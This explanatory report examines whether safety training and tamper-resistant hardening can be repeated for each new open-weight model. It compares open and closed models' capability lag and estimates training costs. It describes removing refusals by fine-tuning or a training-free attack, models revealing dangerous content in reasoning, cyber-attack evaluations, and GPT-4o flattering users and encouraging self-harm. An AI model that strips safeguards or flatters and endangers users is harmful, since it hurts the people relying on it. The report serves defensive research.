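# Can safety training keep pace with the release of open-weight AI models?

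## What has to be repeated when a new open-weight checkpoint appears?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the billions of numbers that a language model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have released open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface.

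A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. Developers save many checkpoints during a project, publish a few, and release new versions later. Other people download the published ones and make modified copies. Before release, many developers give a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The effect of that training is stored in the weights of the trained checkpoint, so someone has to work out how much of the training to repeat for each new checkpoint.

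### Base models, instruction-tuned models and derivatives

The Olmo 3 family lets outsiders follow the whole sequence, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, released the intermediate checkpoints and the training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, the institute first trained a model to predict text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments), and then added two much shorter stages on selected material. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but has not yet had systematic training as an assistant, including training to decline requests.

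The institute turned the base model into instruction-tuned models, the kind people use for chat. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning first. The institute also made a research variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

A derivative is a checkpoint that someone made from another one by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset), merging it with other models, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. The maker is often a different organisation. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists checkpoint chains that include Zephyr, which a Hugging Face team trained from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model, and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. Large companies also build on each other's weights. According to Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports*, some of Nvidia's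 Nemotron models descend from Alibaba's Qwen and others from Llama. A derivative of an instruction-tuned model starts out with that model's refusals, but someone who builds on a base model has to add them.

### Safety training, step by step

A developer first writes or collects harmful requests and pairs them with refusals, then adds harmless requests, including some that look dangerous, and pairs them with helpful answers. The developer mixes these examples into a much larger dataset that also covers mathematics, coding and conversation. The Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One of its safety datasets, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

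In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on the examples to make answers like the written ones more probable. Preference training comes next. Each item pairs a preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same request, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For this step, Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares both probabilities with those from a frozen reference copy of the model.

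Safety pairs can come from the model's own answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three answers from the model for each harmful prompt, then used a special instruction to force an additional refusal. If the three answers included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal became the preferred answer and the unsafe one the rejected answer.

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed answers with a score. The model writes a response, a rule or a second model grades it, and training adjusts the weights to make highly graded responses more likely. For example, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, base a safety score on a judge model that grades each answer from 1 to 5. On a harmful request, a refusal earns the full reward of 1 and complete assistance earns 0. On a harmless request, a helpful answer earns 1 and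 a refusal earns 0. Where the model shows its reasoning, the reasoning counts for a quarter of the reward on harmful requests, because a model can spell out dangerous information in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer.

Testing comes next, and two measures matter most. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 harmful prompts and it answers 12 of them. Its attack success rate is 6%, and lower is safer. The tester then tries 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the model refuses 9 of them, its over-refusal rate is 9%. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model too damaged to write a coherent sentence would also have an attack success rate of 0%, which is why Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, a paper on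 protecting finished models, interpret that rate alongside tests of answer quality and over-refusal.

If the test finds failures, the developer fixes them, typically by adding examples that cover them, retraining and retesting. A single test at the end cannot show which stage caused a failure, because later stages can undo what earlier ones achieved. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints on harmful prompts from two public test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The figures below give the percentage of final answers that their judge model labelled unsafe.

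| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the reduction in unsafe answers. Preference training then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and on AILuminate the finished Instruct model was about twice as likely to give an unsafe answer as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The general-purpose RL-Zero checkpoint, trained from the same base model, had an unsafe rate of 55.7% on SORRY-Bench, higher than the base model's. Because the branches differ in their data and aims, we can't determine from these figures which part of the training made the models less safe. The figures are also based on only one response per prompt.

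*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found a larger decline in safety in Olmo 3. On a set of harmful role-play prompts, the model gave harmful responses 39.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 70.0% after preference training. The researchers chose these prompts because the model's behaviour on them changed, so 70% is a poor estimate of how often it responds harmfully overall. The increase does suggest that a weakness can grow during a training stage that improves the model in other ways.

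### Teaching, hardening and checking

People use "safety training" loosely for three jobs. Teaching trains a model to refuse requests, using the steps above. Hardening makes these refusals more difficult to remove or evade. Checking measures how the model behaves, both as published and after someone has tampered with it.

If someone modifies a copy of the earlier model with the 6% attack success rate, and the copy answers 170 of the same 200 prompts, the copy's rate is 85%. The original safety training worked, but nobody had hardened the model against modification, and testing only the unmodified version would not have revealed this weakness.

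Hardening is by far the least mature of these jobs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer, most of which involve tampering. According to the paper, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so hardening can only make removing them more laborious. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams tested such defences, the best held for several hundred training steps. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one step can process many examples, but independent tests have clearly found weaker resistance than the developers' own tests. Even if a model withstands thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove its safeguards.

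Developers have published little about this. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025, one per organisation. None of it mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tests of what happens after deliberate tampering. They add that developers may have done work they didn't mention.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text is another defence, since it leaves less dangerous knowledge for someone tampering with the model to recover. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering can create fairly durable safeguards when it removes a whole scientific domain. It does not do the same for a general disposition such as refusing harmful requests, and because it happens before pretraining, it cannot help a checkpoint that already exists.

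### Why the work does not carry over by itself

When a developer pretrains a new model from scratch, the weights start as random numbers, so they contain none of the previous model's refusals. The written examples, training code and test prompts can be reused, but the training itself must be repeated on the new weights and may need adjusting. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times, trying four learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) for supervised fine-tuning alone, because they had no theory to predict which settings would suit a given base model.

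The same training recipe also does not guarantee the same result. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining. After identical supervised and preference training, they still differed in capability, which the paper attributes to the pretraining. The reference copy for preference training was each model's own checkpoint from the supervised stage, so it also changes with the model.

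Hardening a model by training also has to be repeated. Muhamed and colleagues review the main trained defences against refusal removal and note that each one requires safety fine-tuning on every new checkpoint, in some cases with special data and a search for suitable settings. Safety checks may need repeating even on the same checkpoint, because a result from one mode can misstate the risk in another. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3, an Alibaba model that can reason at length or answer at once, in both modes. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion.

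Derivatives pose a different problem because they start with their parent's weights and usually its refusals. Further training can weaken those refusals even when the person doing it has no harmful purpose, and researchers have measured this effect in public fine-tunes. Microsoft and Nvidia similarly warn companies that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact, according to Help Net Security's summary of their guidance, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service and tests it only on that task could therefore publish or deploy it without noticing that its protections had weakened.

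### What open release changes

The developer of a closed model can guard against misuse without relying on the model's weights, by filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and shutting off accounts. Developers of open-weight models can offer filters too, and Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released companion models that do this. But whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. The only protection left against a hostile user is whatever the developer built into the weights.

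Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its closed chat model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open model, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

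Both sides of the political argument over open weights acknowledge that a release is hard to undo. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops closed models, has argued that capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them after release, as Axios reports in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, opposes prohibiting open weights but concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The signatories answer that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect.

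Because an open-weight release cannot be undone, releasing a version with repaired safety training only adds another checkpoint. The new version protects the people who choose to download it, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

### Who could do the work

The original developer is the obvious candidate to do the safety work, because it has the examples, code and computing power, and because work it finishes before release reaches everyone who later downloads the model. It is less clear whether the developer has enough reason to do more than the minimum. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. Someone who publishes a derivative takes on the developer's role for that checkpoint, but often lacks the developer's resources.

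Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face store and distribute both original models and derivatives. They could test, label, or harden uploads before distributing them, but the number of uploads makes this difficult. Casper and colleagues mention potentially thousands of new uploads a day, and say that platforms already struggle to identify models that break their content rules.

A company or public body that deploys a model for its staff or customers knows how it will use the model and controls the surrounding software. Outside filters are a real safeguard for this kind of deployer because it has no wish to switch them off. Microsoft and Nvidia advise deployers to keep controls that they can update quickly, since retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. These measures protect the deployer's own service, but they don't stop a stranger from downloading the same weights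 and misusing them.

Muhamed and colleagues claim that open-weight checkpoints appear so rapidly, and can trail the best closed models by so few months, that retraining each one is "difficult to sustain". They mainly mean retraining that hardens a model by making its refusals difficult to remove, so their claim could hold even if developers manage to teach ordinary refusals to every model they release. They conclude that open models need a hardening method that takes few resources and works on finished weights.

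## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

Recent estimates mostly put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, though some are as low as three months or as high as ten. This lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match the capability a closed model has already reached. Muhamed and colleagues give the short lag as one reason it is hard to keep retraining every open checkpoint.

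### Measuring the lag

An open model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. A single test works poorly for comparisons over several years because newer models eventually get almost everything on it right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. An ECI score has no unit and is only useful for comparing models.

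These five rows come from the data that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Model | Weights | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Closed | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about five months behind closed models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to exceed Kimi K2.6's score, 153 days earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro fell 1.39 points short of that score.

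The scores are estimates, however, and the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, so a difference of less than two points from Gemini 3 Pro could easily be noise. Epoch AI therefore resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the index many times. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 passed that test against GPT-5.2, for example, its lag would fall from 153 days to 130.

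The last step is to repeat the comparison for every day in the period and average the lags. Between open releases, the lag grows by a day each day. By the strict count, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind when it came out and would have been 191 days behind when the period ended on 28 May, unless another open model had overtaken it.

### General capability

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The best open model scored on average 8 index points below the best closed one (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure counts a near-tie as catching up, and the lag rises to six months if an open model has to score higher than the closed one.

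An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the gap at 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points. It averaged over levels of capability instead of days, measuring how long open models took to reach each index score after closed models had. Because the method changed and the newer estimate of four months is well within the older interval, we can't conclude that open models have fallen further behind. The gap also varied widely around the average. In 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

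The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses individual models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at the time. CAISI estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and how difficult they are. GLM-5.2's estimated ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

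GLM-5.2's lag is shorter on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on this index and matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### Cyber capability

Researchers have measured the lag most closely for hacking skills, where a capable model without safeguards could do obvious damage. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

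The two ends of the newer range come from two types of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The other is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. On one 32-step network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

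AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model can also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it knows enough about hacking to continue. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the ranges than GLM-5.2. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step range it scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. Its lag on that range must therefore have been longer than seven months, which is outside the headline figure.

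The table below compares estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed models. Every row uses the same model and release date, so the estimates differ only because the tests differ.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
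| Overall capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber ranges, AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Two stronger open models followed within weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company later released the weights. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the 32-step range, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The assessment does not express Kimi K3's lag in months.

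Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of them. Closed models first solved one in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now solved at least one too, but the best closed models succeed much more consistently.

In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. The estimate uses a cyber version of the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this version combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build working attacks. An earlier Lyptus Research analysis of 291 tasks put the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's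 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The AISI and Epoch figures come from different tests and different open models, so they don't show that the lag narrowed by July and widened again by October.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, published when it announced the model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On that benchmark alone, open models would appear to have no lag. But GLM-5.3 scored below both models on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a vulnerability into a working attack.

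Benchmarks also age. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one fixed set to compare models from all periods is a mistake. Once the leading models all score above 90%, a benchmark can't separate them. This is visible in the scores, in percent, that CAISI recorded for GLM-5.2 and two closed models:

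| Benchmark | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 5.7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 36.3 points behind on PortBench, although both test software engineering. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers can't have trained on its tasks. Training on published tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the different gaps, since the gap is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public. Difficulty may also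 contribute, because harder tests leave more room for a difference to appear.

A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the lag over a longer period. It set thresholds on each benchmark, typically five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

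This is probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, which Epoch AI gives as a reason its own estimate of four months may be too low. But the estimate of eight to ten months may be too high. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for open models to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Some of the private benchmarks were also partly exposed to developers of closed models, which could have inflated those models' scores.

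All of these methods also leave out gaps that haven't closed. If a closed model reaches a new level in April and no open model has matched it by October, the gap is at least six months, but it doesn't enter the average until an open model catches up. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that the four-month lag it found behind Opus 4.6 does not predict how soon an open model will repeat those jumps.

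Developers of closed models also leave some models unreleased, for safety or commercial reasons. These usually have no public scores, so the true gap between the best closed and best open models is probably larger than the measured one.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, could let open developers catch up faster than their own research would allow, though the resulting model might copy some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that Kimi K3's cyber results fit the accusation. That suggestion is speculative, because a model could be weak at building attacks for many other reasons, and the government assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't mention distillation.

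### From the lag to safety training

For misuse, the lag that matters is the time until a dangerous capability becomes downloadable. AISI calls this preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and fix weaknesses. If a closed model first shows a dangerous skill on 1 January and open models are six months behind, anyone can download a model with that skill from about 1 July. Defenders who only get access to the closed model on 1 March have four months to prepare. Preparation time ends when the weights are released, which can be later than the announcement. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, for instance, it limited access to selected security partners, according to Axios.

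We cannot infer from the lag how often developers must repeat safety training. A developer that publishes one model a year, each matching a closed model that is a month old, does safety training once a year. Another that publishes twelve models a year must do it twelve times, even if its models only match closed ones from two years ago. The lag also doesn't determine the cost of each round, which depends on the size of the model, the training data and the method.

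Closed models keep improving, so open models can stay within a few months of them only if somebody keeps releasing stronger open models, each of which needs safety training. But one strong release every few months, from any developer, would be enough to keep the lag short. Most other models have little or no effect on it. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A model like this, or a derivative of a two-year-old model, barely changes the lag, but its developer has as much safety work to do as for any other release.

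Muhamed and colleagues are therefore right that open models can trail closed ones by only a few months, at least on public benchmarks. This short lag makes good safeguards more urgent, but it is not evidence that retraining is unaffordable. To show that, they would need to know how many checkpoints there are and how much each would cost to retrain.

If the lag shrank from six months to two, defenders would lose four months of preparation. Developers of open models would also have less time to learn from attempts to misuse comparable closed models and to add those cases to their own training data. Both losses could occur even if the number of training runs stayed the same. With no lag, a dangerous capability could first appear in an open model, and its safeguards would have to work from the first day because nobody could withdraw the model. A hardening method that takes hours would then have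 a clear advantage over one that takes weeks.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models have come closer in ability. If the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every eight months, and open models are eight months behind, closed models can complete tasks twice as long as open models can. If the doubling time and the lag both fall to four months, that ratio stays the same, but defenders have half as much time to prepare. Something like this may be happening in cyber. AISI estimated a doubling time for cyber tasks of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. At the newer rate, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can.

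If the lag grew, defenders would gain time, but the capability would still eventually become downloadable, and it would probably be cheaper to use. AISI calculates that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models did not always get as far. An attacker also needs only a model that is good enough for the attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, even though Barry estimates it was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

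## What does it cost to safety-train one checkpoint?

One training run that hardens a finished model of about 8 billion parameters costs roughly $2 to $30 in rented computing. But one run is rarely enough, and someone also has to prepare the data, try several settings, test the results and check whether the model has become less useful. For a new model, all the training after pretraining can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though most of that pays for abilities other than safety.

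### Data

Harmful prompts can cost almost nothing, because researchers have published large collections of them. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used only 100 harmful prompts to teach models to refuse disguised harmful requests. The models already refused the plain versions of these requests, and the training used that behaviour as its standard, so nobody had to write refusals.

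Finding the prompts that a particular model gets wrong takes more computation. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from a public collection and had Llama-3-8B answer each one 64 times. Three judge models then labelled all 320,000 answers, producing 960,000 labels. The model never answered 2,607 of the prompts harmfully, so it had nothing to learn from them. It answered another five harmfully every time, so they provided no safe answer to copy. That left 2,388 usable prompts, and the reported results come from training on half of those. For a second model, with 3 billion parameters, the researchers had to generate and label another 320,000 answers, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer from one model may not draw one from another.

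*How I Aligned Your Model* uses the same safety prompts for several starting checkpoints. Each model still generates its own answers, but only a few per prompt instead of 64, which takes less compute.

Some methods also need data for a second network. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that preserves a model's refusals while someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. The defence needs a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the model's internal activations into simpler features. Peng and colleagues trained theirs on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the original model had correctly refused. The autoencoder learns from one model's activations, so a newly pretrained model would need its own.

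Faulty data can ruin a training run. Han and colleagues had the model generate its own training answers in an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. Some answers hit the length limit before the model had finished reasoning. Training on these taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. The researchers had to find the fault, remove the bad examples and train again on the remaining 12,266 pairs.

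### Compute

A standard formula estimates how many arithmetic operations a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Reading the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Generating text takes only about two per token because it doesn't adjust the parameters.

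Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. The run needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Nvidia rates its A100 processor at 312 trillion operations a second for this kind of arithmetic, but processors spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, an A100 performs about 125 trillion operations a second and finishes the run in about 3,850 seconds, or just over an hour.

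The 40% assumption is realistic for efficient code. Ettinger and colleagues achieved 41% to 43% when they pretrained the Olmo 3 models on Nvidia's newer H100 processors. The percentage may be lower for a small fine-tuning job with short, uneven examples.

By the same arithmetic, preparing data can take more compute than training on it. If the answers that Gupta and colleagues collected from Llama-3-8B averaged 300 tokens, generating all 320,000 took about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is three times as many as the example run used, not counting the operations the three judges used.

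A full training stage takes more compute, because safety examples are a small part of its data. *mSFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with mixed datasets, applies the formula to each stage of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter version used about 939,000 examples and 2.97 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 66 A100-hours at 40% utilisation. This was 3.4% of post-training operations, and preference training and reinforcement learning made up the rest. All post-training came to about 0.5% of the operations needed to train the model from scratch, and about 0.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

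Reinforcement learning takes more computing time than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to write new answers throughout training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on adding safety material between pretraining and fine-tuning, reports run times on a workstation with four Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 processors. Supervised fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 hours. Reinforcement learning on a model less than half that size took 10 to 13 hours.

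### What changes at a trillion parameters

By the formula, training a trillion-parameter model on the same 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 134 A100-hours. Many models of this size are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One that uses 32 billion per token would need about 4.3 A100-hours. The arithmetic alone is affordable in either case.

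Memory is a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes and fit easily on one 80-gigabyte A100. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 gigabytes, so just holding them takes 25 A100s. A mixture-of-experts model saves little memory, because all its experts normally have to stay loaded.

Ordinary training needs even more memory because it also stores a proposed adjustment and several running averages for every parameter. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, which would fill 200 A100s for a trillion-parameter model. A developer can avoid most of the extra storage by leaving the original weights unchanged and training an adapter, a small add-on to them, but would still need the 25 processors that hold the weights.

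When a job runs on many machines, a fault in one can stop the rest. Ettinger and colleagues had this problem with a model of only 32 billion parameters. A full set of trial runs for preference training needed about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Their reinforcement learning took about five days, and they lost at least one of those days to similar problems.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the setup. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy used to develop Olmo 3, one group of processors generates answers while another uses them to update the weights. Generating the answers took most of the time and energy. At a trillion parameters, each group would need enough memory for its own copy of the model, and the developer would have to keep copying the updated weights to the group that generates answers.

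Most people who publish derivatives can't meet these requirements. A company that has just pretrained a trillion-parameter model already owns or rents the machines, so it only has to give up machine time that it could use for something else.

### Run times of four trained defences

Muhamed and colleagues measured four defences that harden a finished model by training it further. The run times below are for one setting on one A100, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

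The table converts hours to dollars at $2 an hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues assumed for an H100 at the end of 2025. The A100 is older and slower and should rent for less, so these costs are probably too high.

| Defence | What the training does | One run | Cost of one run | Cost of three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers | 1 hour | $2 | $6 |
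| RepBend | Reshapes those activations while preserving harmless ones | 5 hours | $10 | $30 |
| ReFAT | Teaches the model to refuse even when the activations that drive refusal are suppressed | 8 hours | $16 | $48 |
| LAT | Teaches the model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed | 15 hours | $30 | $90 |

Circuit Breakers and LAT both update the model 150 times, with 16 examples per update, so the number of training examples doesn't explain why LAT takes 15 times as long. The main reason is probably that, before each update, LAT takes another 16 to 32 steps to search for a disturbance that makes the model misbehave.

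If run time grew in proportion to parameter count, one run on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $250 with Circuit Breakers and $3,750 with LAT. These are rough guesses, because nobody has shown that the same number of training steps would be enough for a model that large. They also exclude the cost of the engineering needed to run the job on many machines. Still, they suggest that the rental cost of one run would not stop a large developer from hardening its models.

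### Why one run is not enough

A setting that works on one model can fail on another. Muhamed and colleagues tested each defended model with an attack that removes refusals without training. Circuit Breakers reduced the attack success rate from 85.1% to 1.1% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 90.7% to 77.6% on Qwen3-8B. RepBend reduced it to 5.5% on Gemma-2-9B but left it at 81.0% on Mistral-7B.

The comparison between Llama-3 and Qwen3 isn't entirely fair, because the Llama-3 results come from checkpoints that earlier researchers had defended and published, whereas Muhamed and colleagues trained the other models themselves. The earlier researchers may have spent longer finding good settings. But poor implementation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Muhamed and colleagues' own version of Circuit Breakers cut the rate to 0% on Yi-1.5-9B and 6.5% on GLM-4-9B.

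They searched for settings in up to three rounds. First they tried three settings for each defence on each model and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate. If that rate was still above 50%, they trained again for about twice as many steps, which usually helped little or not at all. Finally, they had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, propose a setting based on the earlier results, but its suggestions never beat the best setting already found.

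For Circuit Breakers on Qwen3, this search took about six A100-hours: three for the first settings, two for the longer run and one for Claude's suggestion. At $2 an hour, that cost Muhamed and colleagues about $12, and the model still answered more than three-quarters of the harmful prompts after the attack. The next step would be to search more widely or switch to another defence. Trying all four defences with three settings each would take 87 A100-hours, or $174.

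The search is therefore still cheap for a model of this size. The greater burden may be the time it takes from someone who understands the methods well enough to choose the settings and recognise a bad result. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that their editing method is 30 to 450 times cheaper than the trained defences, but that ratio compares single runs and leaves out the search on both sides.

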